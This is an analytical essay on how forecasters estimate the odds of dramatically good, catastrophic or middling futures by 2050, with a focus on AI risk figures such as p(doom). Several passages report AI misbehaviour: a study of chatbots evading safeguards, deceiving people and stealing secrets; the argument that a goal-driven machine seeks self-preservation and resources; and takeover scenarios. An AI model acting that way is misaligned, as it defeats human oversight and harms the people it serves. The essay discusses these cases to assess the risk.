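# Estimating the chances of a dramatically good, a catastrophic and a middling future by mid-century

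## What is being estimated, and why there is no record to count from

Futurists, heads of AI companies and researchers often put a percentage on how the next few decades will turn out. A full estimate splits 100% among three descriptions of the world in 2050, so raising the probability of one means lowering that of another. In the dramatically good world, life is far better than today for most people, with, for example, very long healthy lives and material abundance. In the catastrophic world, some event has killed a large share of humanity, though authors differ on how large. Every other future counts as middling, from mild decline to steady, ordinary progress. Someone might answer 20%, 10% and 70%, in that order.

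The chances of the two extreme futures depend mostly on transformative technology, meaning technology that would change human life about as much as farming or industry did. Today the usual example is advanced AI. Many authors ask instead about existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have become. This overlaps with catastrophe but isn't the same. A plague that killed half of humanity would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors rebuilt. A permanent worldwide tyranny could be existential even if it killed few people.

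### Probability with and without a count

A gambler can check whether a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six by rolling it a few thousand times. If an insurer's mortality table shows that 1,000 of every 100,000 customers aged sixty died within a year, the insurer prices the next sixty-year-old's policy on a 1% risk. Both probabilities are frequencies in many similar cases.

The twenty-first century happens only once, so there is no set of past outcomes from which to count how often it goes well or badly. The percentages in this field are instead subjective probabilities, which are numbers from 0 to 100% that express how strongly a person expects something, given what they know. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 published claims about the chances of 13 kinds of hazard, and describes this notion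 of probability as the dominant one in the study of existential risk. A person starts from a prior, which is a belief held before looking at the evidence, and then revises it by Bayes' theorem, a rule for how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. The person also has to give reasons for the estimate, so that others can challenge those reasons.

A subjective probability can be reasonable even when the event turns out to have been impossible. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) gives the example of the first atomic test, which some people feared might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but those who had to decide in 1945 did not, and on Bostrom's account they faced a real risk in the only sense that can guide a decision.

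The rest of the vocabulary comes from ordinary forecasting. Consider a commuter who wonders whether tomorrow's train will be late. It was late on 10 of her last 50 journeys, so the base rate, which is how often the event happened among comparable past cases, is 20%. The 50 journeys are her reference class, the set of cases she chose as comparable. Choosing a different reference class can change the base rate. If she expects snow, she might count only the four snowy mornings. The train was late on three of them, which gives a base rate of 75%, but from far fewer journeys.

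Suppose she also thinks that if her train is late, she has a 50% chance of missing her first meeting. That is a conditional probability, the probability that one thing happens if another does. Multiplying it by the 20% chance of a late train gives a 10% chance that the train is late and she misses the meeting.

The methods for grading such numbers come from weather forecasting. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rained on about one in ten of the days to which she gave a 10% chance of rain. But she could achieve that by announcing the yearly average every morning. A stricter test is a scoring rule, a formula that grades each forecast once the outcome is known. The best-known one, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for dry), so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't. If she really believes the chance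 is 70%, she expects an average score of 0.21 if she says 70%, 0.25 if she says 50% and 0.30 if she says 100%. A scoring rule is called proper if, as here, the forecaster expects her best score when she reports her real belief.

### Why the usual tools fail here

Humanity has never gone extinct, and no transformative technology has yet destroyed a civilisation, so we can't start by counting past cases, as the commuter does. For a few hazards, smaller events provide a partial substitute. Bostrom notes that small asteroids strike the Earth often enough for astronomers to estimate how often a large one should, but that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent even in a milder form.

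Beard and colleagues point out that in estimates of existential risk, the starting belief, or prior, matters disproportionately because evidence is sparse. Two people who disagree about how often a coin lands heads will converge after a few hundred tosses, however far apart they began. But if one person starts at 1% for a catastrophe and another at 30%, and hardly any evidence arrives that both accept as relevant, they may still be about that far apart decades later.

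Humanity's survival so far is weaker evidence than it looks that the risk of extinction is low. Bostrom asks the reader to suppose that life on most Earth-like planets dies out before intelligence evolves. Any intelligent observers would still find themselves on a planet where life had survived. The argument applies less to catastrophes that leave survivors, because people remain to count them.

With so little to count, people rely on intuition, which Bostrom suspects is skewed by a "good-story bias". People find a scenario plausible when it resembles films and novels, so they may underrate sudden extinction with no survivors, which would make a poor film. He thinks correcting for this bias might raise the estimate of overall existential risk, though he calls the evidence on how people misjudge risk ambiguous.

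These forecasts also can't be graded properly afterwards. Beard and colleagues quote the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions "are not amenable to experimental verification — at least not more than once". Measuring calibration requires many forecasts of a similar kind, and 2050 will have only one outcome. Suppose three people give extinction by 2050 a probability of 0%, 10% and 50%, and humanity survives. Their Brier scores are 0, 0.01 and 0.25, so the person who called extinction impossible gets the best score. That ranking is weak evidence of who reasoned best, because if extinction had reversed it, nobody would be left to do the grading. Betting is a poor test of sincerity for the same reason. Bostrom remarks that only a fool would bet on human extinction, since the winner could never collect.

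A forecast can also affect whether the event happens. If a government acts on a warning, it may prevent the disaster, and the warning will then look wrong. Beard and colleagues therefore read most estimates as conditional on business as usual, meaning that people go on reducing the risk about as hard as they did when the estimate was made. They suspect that this usually overstates the danger because it leaves out future safeguards, though they allow that economic growth can also make global systems more fragile.

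### The first numbers

People gave odds on disaster before anyone studied existential risk as a subject. Bostrom cites a report that President Kennedy once put the chance of nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union "somewhere between one out of three and even". Three writers working between 1996 and 2003 did much to establish the practice of giving odds for humanity as a whole.

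In *The end is nigh*, the philosopher John Leslie (1996) estimated the chance of human extinction within the next 500 years. He began with 5%, a "guesstimate" based on a survey of dangers: nuclear and biological weapons, loss of the ozone layer, runaway warming, new diseases, high-energy physics experiments, and computers that might overtake and replace people. He then raised the figure to 40% because of the doomsday argument, which the cosmologist Brandon Carter had devised about a dozen years earlier.

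The argument is that being alive now is evidence for early extinction, because an observation favours whichever hypothesis makes it less surprising. If humanity dies out within the next century, people alive today occupy a fairly ordinary place in human history, since the population has grown so fast that roughly one in ten of all humans ever born is alive now. If humanity instead lasts for many more centuries or settles the galaxy, perhaps only one human in 10,000, or fewer than one in ten million, lives at this time.

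Bayes' theorem shows how much weight Leslie gave the argument. In its odds form, the theorem multiplies the odds before the evidence by the number of times likelier the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. A 5% chance is odds of 1 to 19 and a 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3, so to move from 5% to 40%, Leslie must have treated living now as about 13 times likelier if extinction comes soon. His own illustration, one in ten against one in 10,000, gives a factor of 1,000, which would raise 5% to about 98%. The comparison is rough, because the one-in-ten figure assumes extinction within a century rather than five. Still, Leslie seems to have taken the argument seriously but used his judgment to discount it heavily.

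Others would give the doomsday argument even less weight. Bostrom holds that it may be sound in theory but that some of its conditions don't hold for humans. Beard and colleagues found that authors had used versions of it to support very different conclusions, from a chance below 2.5% that humanity dies out within 5,100 years to a 20% chance that it does so within the next century. They rate this type of argument very low for rigour but grant that it may help to shape a prior.

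Leslie also changed his estimate. In the book that followed his article, he put the chance of surviving five centuries at "perhaps as high as 70 per cent", which leaves 30% for extinction instead of 40%. Ronald Bracewell, a Stanford engineer, reviewed the book in *Apocalypse sooner or later* (Times Higher Education, 1996) and complained that Leslie had listed many separate dangers and then simply reported what he felt inclined to say. Leslie's excuse for not combining the separate risks was that the total could not exceed 100%. Bracewell was right that this is no obstacle. An actuary multiplies the chances of surviving each risk, so two independent risks of 10% leave 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% survival and a total risk of 19%, and no list of risks can push the total past 100%. But an actuary can take the individual risks from death tables, while Leslie would have had to guess them, and also guess whether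 the dangers were independent. In *Risking human extinction* (1999), Leslie concluded that humans "may well have a good chance" of lasting five centuries.

Bostrom's figure covers a wider range of outcomes. His 2002 paper defined an existential risk as one that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential", which would include a civilisation stuck forever at today's level of technology. He thought it would be misguided to set the probability below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher, but he gave no date. He presented the figure as a subjective opinion, and said that even a 1% risk would deserve serious attention given the stakes. His later paper *Existential Risk* described estimates of 10–20% for the present century as fairly typical among people who had examined the question, and again warned that they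 relied heavily on subjective judgment.

In a 2003 book, Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, gave odds of "no better than 50-50" that "our present civilisation on earth" would survive to the end of the century. Tickell, who had more faith in human ingenuity, quotes the sentence in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*. Rees's odds concern the end of a civilisation, which people could outlive. The publisher's description of the American edition, *Our final hour* (Rees, 2003), instead gives "humanity" itself a 50-50 chance of surviving the next century. Rees did warn that technology could foreclose the whole human future, in a passage that appears in the South China Morning Post's *Scientists*, but he attached no odds to that warning there. The reviewer in The Independent's *Our Final Century by Martin Rees* found the 50-50 figure eye-catching and close to guesswork.

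So 40%, 25% and 50% are answers to different questions. Converting them to a common date helps only a little. Spreading Leslie's 40% evenly over 500 years gives about 10% per century and a little over 5% by 2050. Doing the same with Rees's 50% gives about 28% by 2050, but for a different and milder event. Bostrom's figure has no time horizon, so it cannot be converted. There is also little reason to think the danger is spread evenly, since all three expected new technologies to change it.

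None of the three figures divides the probability of avoiding disaster between good and middling futures, either. Leslie's 60% chance of survival includes both a golden age and five centuries of muddling through. In *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*, Rees (2019) called this the century in which humans could start a transition to far more capable beings, or could foreclose that future through their own folly, but he gave no probability for either.

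### P(doom) and the turn to AI

The shorthand p(doom) narrowed the question to AI. It informally means a person's subjective probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. The earliest known use is in a May 2009 comment by the programmer Tim Tyler on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. The term was used mostly by that community and AI researchers until 2023, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-4 and several prominent scientists began to warn the public about AI.

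People can easily exchange estimates under the short label "p(doom)", but the estimates are hard to compare because the label has several meanings. The essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of them: that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after the arrival of AI that matches human abilities, or shortly after the arrival of AI that far exceeds them. Someone who doubts that such machines are coming could honestly give a tiny number for the first and a large one for the last. A reader commenting on the essay added that the figure usually leaves out what people do about the risk, so it sounds fixed when strict global regulation, for instance, might lower it a great deal.

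In 2002, Bostrom ranked badly programmed superintelligence (a machine far more intelligent than people, with the wrong goals) fourth among the routes to extinction, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation that someone switches off. AI has since moved to first place, partly because AI systems have improved so quickly, and partly because a machine that could outthink people would affect most of the other risks on the list, by producing cures and defences or by making weapons.

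## What advocates of transformative technology have said, and the reasons they gave

Advocates of transformative technology have also estimated the odds, and some of their estimates are more pessimistic than their enthusiasm would suggest. Most of the estimates come from interviews, podcasts and blog posts, where advocates seldom say exactly which event they mean or by what date.

### The futurists

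In April 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published an essay in Wired about the dangers of genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things at the scale of atoms) and robotics. He cited two estimates of the risk of extinction, Leslie's 30% and one from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who looks forward to people gradually merging with their machines. Kurzweil thought humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through", and added that he had "always been accused of being an optimist".

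Kurzweil gave no date and didn't define "making it through". His wording leaves up to a 50% chance of failure, so Kurzweil, though an optimist, may have allowed for more risk than Leslie did. Joy complained that neither estimate covered the "many horrid outcomes" short of extinction. He gave no percentage of his own, but thought it more than likely that the robotic future would work out less well than some people imagined. This is a modest claim, because a future could fall short of Kurzweil's hopes and still be decent. Joy based it on a career spent struggling to build reliable software, which had taught him that people overestimate their own designs.

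Joy wanted researchers to give up work on self-replicating technologies. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these developments were inevitable and that society should respond with ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. His odds therefore seem to be about how well people will handle the technology, given that it arrives.

In *The Singularity Principles*, an episode of the London Futurists podcast, David Wood, who chairs the discussion group of the same name, gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2030. By AGI he means AI that matches or outperforms nearly every individual human. Both percentages cover only AGI's arrival, not what happens afterwards, and Wood said the timing depends on what people do. His co-host, Calum Chace, saw three routes to a good outcome: luck, a mathematical way of keeping AI's goals in line with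 human ones, or a merger of people with the machines. Wood proposed a fourth, progress in settling moral questions, but Chace doubted that people could manage that before AGI arrived.

In a February 2023 blog post, *The rise of AI*, Wood (2023) supposed "for the sake of the argument" that AI had a one in ten chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2038. He used the figure to contrast people who would call those odds fine with people who would call them terrible, not as his own estimate. In *2026 in memes*, Wood (2026) described humanity as facing three broad possibilities from around 2029 or even sooner. He called a global pause on new frontier AI models the only reliable route to a flourishing future.

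The philosopher David Pearce, who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, wrote in *Is Humanity Accelerating Towards… Apocalypse?* (2012) that most futurists' predictions "reveal more about personality, preoccupations and capacity for wish-fulfillment of the author" than about the future. He still made predictions of his own. He feared a nuclear war that might kill tens or even hundreds of millions of people, and he also expected people to rewrite their own genes until they had eliminated suffering, ageing and disease. He gave no odds for either. Both could happen, one after the other, in which case a judgement of the world in 2050 would depend on which of these changes had happened by then.

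Pearce also relayed a timeline from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that put human-level AGI in 2023, a worldwide "AGI Nanny" to ward off existential risks in 2026, and the singularity, when machine intelligence far surpasses ours, in 2030. Human-level AGI did not arrive in 2023, and as of late 2026 there is no AGI Nanny. The timeline gives no probabilities, so readers can't tell how confident Goertzel was in its dates.

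The examples of Joy and Kurzweil partly support Pearce's suspicion. Joy also thought intelligent robots were possible by 2030, so he and Kurzweil disagreed less about whether such machines could be built than about whether to welcome them. But Joy gave reasons that others could examine, and a gloomy temperament would not make those reasons wrong.

### The builders and investors

At a summit in Washington on 17 September 2025, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his p(doom). Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Neither estimate has a date, and reports differed on what the bad outcome meant. Axios explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25%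 chance things go really, really badly'* took "badly" to include serious misuse of AI and threats to the systems a society runs on.

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI models are unpredictable, and therefore hard to control, because "we grow them more than we build them". His hope for AI comes partly from medicine. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within three or four years, and Fortune (2025) reported that Amodei sees AI as the only means of tackling such problems in biology. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) previewed a January 2026 essay in which he called the coming period a "rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

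In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems do what people intend, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that he also said Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. He was publicly backing Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the company and accused the leading AI developers of "gambling with our lives". However, Hubinger added that Anthropic was "trying its best", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

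Hubinger named an event and a period, so a reader can try to extend his figure to 2050. If every decade carried the same 10% risk, the total by 2050 would be about 22%. But he may well think the danger peaks when superintelligence first appears and falls if people survive it, in which case 22% overstates his view.

The other well-known estimates are looser. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has put his p(doom) as high as 20%. In July 2025, after xAI released its Grok 4 model, he said that AI would most likely be good, and that if it wasn't, he would "at least like to be alive to see it happen". That explains why he builds AI despite the risk, but not how he reached 20%. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave a figure of 12% in August 2025, while debating whether his own proposal to speed up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones could protect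 people from superintelligent AI.

Two prominent advocates have put the risk of catastrophe from AI at or near zero. In April 2024, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid wiping us out. The investor Marc Andreessen said 0% that June. Both have argued that the urge to dominate is a product of evolution, and that machines would lack it because they did not evolve.

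Andreessen probably meant "too small to bother with" rather than exactly zero, since under Bayes' theorem no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. LeCun's comparison with an asteroid implies a lower probability than his percentage does. An asteroid as large as the one that killed off the dinosaurs arrives roughly once in 100 million years, which is about a one in a million chance per century. His ceiling of 0.01% is a hundred times higher.

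### How well the reasons hold up

Many of these forecasts start from a trend in computing. Joy expected computers to be powerful enough for an intelligent robot by 2030. He also thought it quite likely that within 20 years engineers would know how to make assemblers, tiny machines that could build almost any product from its atoms, but this did not happen. Joy had earlier set nanotechnology aside after physicists told him it might not work. He changed his mind in the summer of 1999, when a colleague told him that molecular-scale electronics had become practical. His reversal shows how sensitive a forecast can be to a single step in a trend.

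Amodei drew a more cautious lesson from fast growth when he talked about jobs at the 2025 summit: "When an exponential is moving very quickly, you can't be sure" (quoted in Axios, *Washington's next big debate*, 2025). Wood argues that the exact curve hardly matters. In *The Oligarch Control Problem* and earlier posts on his blog, dw2 (2025), he responds to the science writer Adam Becker, who points out that exponential trends slow down or stop. Wood replies that progress needs only to reach the point where AI helps to design better AI. He may be right, but his argument concerns whether and when powerful AI arrives. A trend in computing is almost no evidence of whether people will be glad of the result, which is why Joy and Kurzweil could look at similar trends and disagree.

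Optimists often fill that gap with trust that society will adapt. Goertzel, whom Wood quotes, rejects despondency because he sees "currents of love and wisdom" that people can tap into by building compassionate AI and working alongside it. Wood offers firmer evidence, noting that societies have acted against drunk driving, dangerous car designs, acid rain and the chemicals that thinned the ozone layer, and that Reagan and Gorbachev wound down a nuclear arms race. Most of these successes needed laws or treaties, so they are better evidence for organised effort than for trust. In most cases, people could also see or measure the damage while there was still time to respond.

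People disagree about whether AI would leave room to learn from mistakes. Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, warns that strict precautionary rules prevent people from learning because they forbid trial and error. Wood agrees where a failure causes local "harm", because people can grow wiser from it, but he wants different rules where a failure could bring global "ruin". More's argument is strong if AI accidents start small and grow gradually, but not if the first serious accident could leave nobody able to learn from it. In that case, humanity's long record of overcoming problems offers little comfort.

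Analogies with earlier technologies can support either optimism or pessimism. Joy compared newer technologies with the atomic bomb. The physicists began work on it because they feared Nazi Germany but continued after Germany's defeat, which Joy attributed to momentum. He wrote in Wired that they had also worried a test might set fire to the atmosphere, until a revised calculation reduced the estimated chance of destroying the world to three in a million. Hubinger's estimate of 10% is more than 30,000 times as large. Joy thought the newer technologies might be harder to restrain than the bomb because competing companies, rather than government laboratories, were developing them.

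Axios instead asks readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Both comparisons show how much risk people normally accept, but they don't measure how much risk AI poses. An aircraft maker can estimate risk from millions of flights, while someone who gives superintelligence a 10% chance of catastrophe has no comparable record.

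The difficulty of controlling AI is a better reason than any of these, because experiments can strengthen or weaken it. In June 2025 Anthropic published a study in which chatbots tried to evade safeguards, deceive people and steal corporate secrets. The scenarios were fictional, so the study shows that models can behave in these ways, but not how often they would in ordinary use. It is evidence against the argument that only evolved creatures have dangerous motives. dw2 gives a theoretical reply to that argument, which is that a machine with any goal has reason to keep itself running and gather resources, since both help with almost any goal.

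Even so, the control problem doesn't yield a particular number, because having no plan today is about as consistent with an estimate of 10% as with one of 60%. The estimate depends on whether someone finds a plan in time and whether companies would go ahead without one. Those are guesses about research and politics, and Hubinger doesn't separate them in his short statement.

People who accept the same facts can also combine them in opposite ways. More, borrowing from the writer Rohit Krishnan, listed eight conditions that must all hold for AI to pose an existential risk, including that the AI is truly intelligent, deceptive and impossible to control. If the conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all eight is about 0.4%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 17%. Wood objects that catastrophe could come by many separate routes, including hacking, design flaws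 and unforeseen clashes between AI systems, so each route adds to the total risk. Three independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance of at least one occurring. Wood's approach seems closer to how complicated systems fail, but the result is useful only if someone can justify the 10% estimates.

Some speakers give a number because they want people to act. Amodei told Axios that being realistic about the dangers is key to a good outcome. Coxon wants the government to step in. The reporter Amrith Ramkumar said on TPT that Coxon joined Anthropic for its reputation on safety and concluded within months that competition and the race with China prevent any company from building AI safely. Wood says that futurists risk ending up like Cassandra, whose warnings nobody heeded, and would rather be like Archimedes and find a lever that moves the world. Wanting to prompt action is a fair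 reason to speak up, but it isn't evidence that the number is right, and it gives the speaker some incentive to choose a memorable one.

### The missing number for a good future

Of the people above, only Amodei put a percentage on things going very well. Kurzweil came close with "better than even", but he was estimating the chance of coming through a dangerous period rather than of prospering afterwards. Amodei's two figures add up to 100%, which leaves no chance of a middling future. He may have been speaking loosely, or assuming that very powerful AI is coming and that its effects will be either extremely good or extremely bad.

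That assumption greatly changes the estimate for 2050. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by then, as Wood thought, and Amodei's split applies only if it arrives, there is a 12.5% chance that AI makes things go very badly and a 37.5% chance that it makes them go very well. The remaining 50% is the chance of a world without AGI, which would probably be middling. The chance of a very good outcome is half of Amodei's 75% because it now accounts for the possibility that AGI hasn't arrived. This calculation combines figures that Wood and Amodei never meant to be combined, and it ignores any delay between the arrival of AGI and its effects.

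More often, reporters and readers work out the chance of a good future themselves, by subtracting the chance of doom from 100%. Windows Central commented that a 25% chance of AI dooming us all means a 75% chance that it won't. The subtraction is correct, but, as with Leslie's chance of survival, "not doomed" covers far more outcomes than "really, really well". If doom means only extinction, "not doomed" even includes permanent tyranny.

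Bostrom's essay *The Future of Humanity* (2009) sorts possible futures into extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. The middle two fall between the extremes, and a single p(doom) figure does not show their probability separately. Some forecasters think a middling future is the most likely. The consultancy BCG used 100 trends and more than a century of data to assess the future that Musk and others predict, in which AI and robotics make the world almost unrecognisable. It judged that future possible but not the most likely path over the next 25 years. A method built on past trends tends to find continuity, though, so BCG's judgment is weaker evidence against people who expect a break with the past.

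Forethought, a research organisation, separates the chance that humanity survives from the value of the future if it does. In one example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving, and if it survives, the future is worth on average 10% of the best one feasible. Multiplying the two gives an expected value of 8%. Removing all risk of extinction would raise that to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would instead raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Forethought chose these numbers for illustration, and the best feasible future is a much harder standard to reach than an excellent life for most people in 2050. Still, the example shows that a very good outcome can be rare even when humanity will probably survive.

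Advocates say far more about what good futures would look like than about how likely they are. For a competition in 2022, Wood wrote a year-by-year timeline to 2045, which *Mind phones, healthy 135-year olds, superintelligent AI that sets us lessons* presents as something to look forward to. Such a timeline can make a good future easier to imagine and work towards. But it doesn't show how likely that future is, and each added event is one more thing that has to happen for the whole timeline to come true.

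### Why people state a number at all

Amodei has complained that everyone assumes both the optimists and the doomers are exaggerating, and that nobody asks "what if they're right?" Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) took up his question. The suspicion of exaggeration is understandable, since nearly everyone who gives a figure has something to gain from it.

Hubinger's statement seems unlikely to have been marketing, although many people read it that way because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion, and calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Axios reported this charge alongside the opposite one, that Hubinger had blundered. Telling investors that the company has no plan for controlling its main product would probably put them off, and leading AI researchers had been saying similar things for years. Axios had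 also counted at least ten people who left the biggest AI companies over grave concerns about the technology, and people who resign have little reason to advertise their former employer.

Low numbers can also serve a speaker's interests. Andreessen's firm invests in technology companies, and Meta employed LeCun when he gave his figure. Public alarm could bring rules that cost both businesses money. This doesn't show that either man is insincere. A speaker's interests are a reason to check the argument more closely, but the argument may still be sound. It is also a mistake to dismiss an argument because the speaker is wrong about something else. dw2 complains that Becker does this by dismissing Musk's fears about AI because Musk is naive about settling Mars.

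Wanting to warn people can distort the figure a person gives. On the day Amodei gave his 25%, he and his co-founder Jack Clark also cautioned that AI was likely to take over jobs. Shibu (2025), in *The CEO of a $183 Billion AI Startup*, reported that they felt a "need to warn the world". A person with that aim might round up to get attention or down to sound reasonable, and a listener can't tell which.

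Some critics treat a stated p(doom) mainly as a signal that the speaker belongs to the group that takes AI risk seriously. Axios notes that inside an AI company, "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something unprecedented, while the public hears a safety alarm. If Hubinger's colleagues use "10%" in that way, an outsider can learn little about the size of the risk from their agreement, because ten people giving that figure have not made ten separate estimates.

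Wood calls people who dismiss the risk "AGI ostriches", after online arguments with people who put the chance of AGI at zero and refused to read anything to the contrary. He suspects that some of them can't bear to think about extinction. He also blames his own side, because he thinks its overconfidence gives outsiders a reason to dismiss the whole subject. He uses the phrase "Singularity Shadow" for the hype and false certainty that surround predictions of the singularity, including certainty about its date and outcome.

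A change of mind is harder to attribute to salesmanship or temperament. Paul Christiano, who has published a detailed breakdown of his own odds, long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe. In September 2026 he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). He was announcing a new safety role at OpenAI, which gave him a reason to stress the danger, but he was also giving up his earlier, more hopeful view.

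## Defining the outcomes and the time horizon

Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed Paul Christiano's estimate of AI risk at 10–20%, while newspaper headlines that May put it at 50%. He gave both figures, for different outcomes, in a podcast interview that Fortune (2023) reported. He put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most people dead at 10–20%, and the chance of "doom" soon after AI reaches human level at roughly 50%. His idea of doom includes futures in which most people survive but AI takes control or something else goes permanently wrong.

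Many disagreements about 2050 arise partly because forecasters are estimating different things. Before comparing two estimates, a reader needs to know what each forecaster counts as catastrophic, middling and dramatically good, by what date the outcome has to happen, and what the forecaster assumes will happen before then.

### What counts as catastrophe

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, which today means more than 800 million people, but leaves humanity able to recover. This is a much looser threshold than 10% of people dying. Their examples include mass unemployment, the collapse of democratic institutions and the 1918 flu, which killed 50 to 100 million people. That was about 3% to 6% of everyone then alive, too few to meet a 10% threshold for deaths. A forecaster thinking of unemployment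 should give a far higher probability of catastrophe than one thinking of deaths.

A catastrophe is existential if humanity can never recover from it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such endpoints. Human extinction means that everyone has died. Irreversible collapse means that people may survive but can never rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity loses all meaningful influence over its future, though people may remain alive and prosperous.

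Each endpoint needs its own evidence. People live all over the world in very different conditions, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene, adapt or hide would fail. Disempowerment could happen without a disaster if people handed over one decision after another until they had no realistic way to take them back. Extinction is one form of existential catastrophe, so nobody can consistently consider it more likely than existential catastrophe as a whole.

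If catastrophe means many deaths, an AI takeover that kills no one doesn't count as one. The forecaster then has to decide whether a world of healthy, wealthy people who no longer control anything is middling or even dramatically good. Two forecasters could both expect that world and put it in opposite categories.

### Christiano's separate figures

Christiano tried to clear up the confusion in April 2023 by answering several versions of the question. He gave a 22% chance that AI takes over. He also gave a 20% chance that more than half of all people die within ten years of the arrival of "powerful AI", which he defined as AI able to make human labour obsolete, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future in the same ten years.

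These outcomes overlap, so adding them up would count some futures two or three times. Christiano's smaller figures make it possible to divide them into outcomes that don't overlap:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takes over and most people die | 11% |
| AI takes over and most people survive | 11% |
| Most people die without a takeover, for example in a more destructive war | 9% |
| The future is irreversibly damaged in some other way | 15% |
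| None of these | 54% |

The two takeover rows add up to Christiano's 22%, the two rows in which most people die add up to 20%, and the first four rows add up to 46%. The 15% covers people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments during very fast change. More than half of his 46% chance of "doom" therefore involves no mass death, and about half involves no AI takeover.

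The table contains two approximations. Christiano gave a ten-year limit for the deaths but not for the takeovers, though he told a reader that almost all of his takeover probability falls within those ten years. He also counted the whole 9% as irreversible damage, which assumes that a world that had lost most of its people could never rebuild. He later said he had been imprecise about that.

His 54% includes any outcome that humanity could still put right, even a dictatorship that lasts a thousand years and then falls, so it is not his probability of a good future.

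Christiano also warned against taking the figures too literally. He said they had "0.5 significant figures" and that he might answer 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without learning anything new. The only figure that had much to do with his work was the 15% chance that AI systems built by humans take over. The other 7% of his takeover estimate comes from AI systems that those systems build.

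A breakdown like this can change how two people's estimates compare. In a 2025 debate, Vitalik Buterin gave a p(doom) of 12%, about a quarter of Christiano's 46%. He also gave at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050, which makes up about three-quarters of his p(doom). Christiano's nearest figure is 20%, but it covers the death of most people rather than all, and its ten-year window could end after 2050. His probability of extinction by 2050 might therefore be no higher than Buterin's.

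### The case against the term "p(doom)"

In *Stop talking about p(doom)*, Isaac King argues that people who want to reduce the risk should drop the term. His first objection is that it has many meanings, and people disagree about each for different reasons. Two people who disagree about whether AI will kill everyone within ten years may be disagreeing about whether today's language models can lead to AGI. A question about what would happen after superintelligence arrives takes its arrival for granted, so the disagreement is about how hard it would be to control.

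A reader's comment on King's essay shows how badly people can misunderstand each other when they define p(doom) differently. Alice says her p(doom) is 90%, meaning that humanity will probably lose control of its future. Bob says his is 5%, so AI is worth building. Alice concludes that Bob thinks people will probably stay in control, but Bob is talking about extinction. He thinks a loss of control is 95% likely and accepts it for the sake of progress. They expect nearly the same future and disagree about whether it would be bad, but no one could tell this from their numbers.

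King's other objections are about persuasion. Most people find both explicit probabilities and the idea of AI killing everyone strange, so he expects them to reject the two together. He points out that campaigners persuaded the public to worry about nuclear war and climate change without leading with such numbers. He adds that when insiders use the term to show they belong, they are tempted to give high figures, and outsiders can easily dismiss all "doomers" after one of them argues badly. He recommends naming the exact event when talking to people who are comfortable with probability, and using plain words such as "risky" with everyone else.

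Some readers defended the term. One commenter thought that believing AI might kill everyone was a far stronger sign of group membership than using the term. Another defence is that "I'm worried about AI" is no more precise than "50%". Some of the ambiguity would matter less if a machine suddenly seized control and killed everyone soon after AGI arrived, because most definitions of doom would then describe the same event. The ambiguity matters more if people lose control gradually, as Christiano and others think they might.

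King's first objection is the strongest, and forecasters can answer it by stating the event and the date. His advice about persuasion may be right, but an unpopular way of expressing a risk can still be accurate.

### What counts as dramatically good

Good outcomes have had less attention, and their definitions differ even more. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) sorts the very long-term future into four types. On a status quo trajectory, civilisation stays broadly as it is. On a catastrophe trajectory, one or more events significantly harm it. On a technological transformation trajectory, radical breakthroughs fundamentally change its course, and on an astronomical trajectory it spreads into space.

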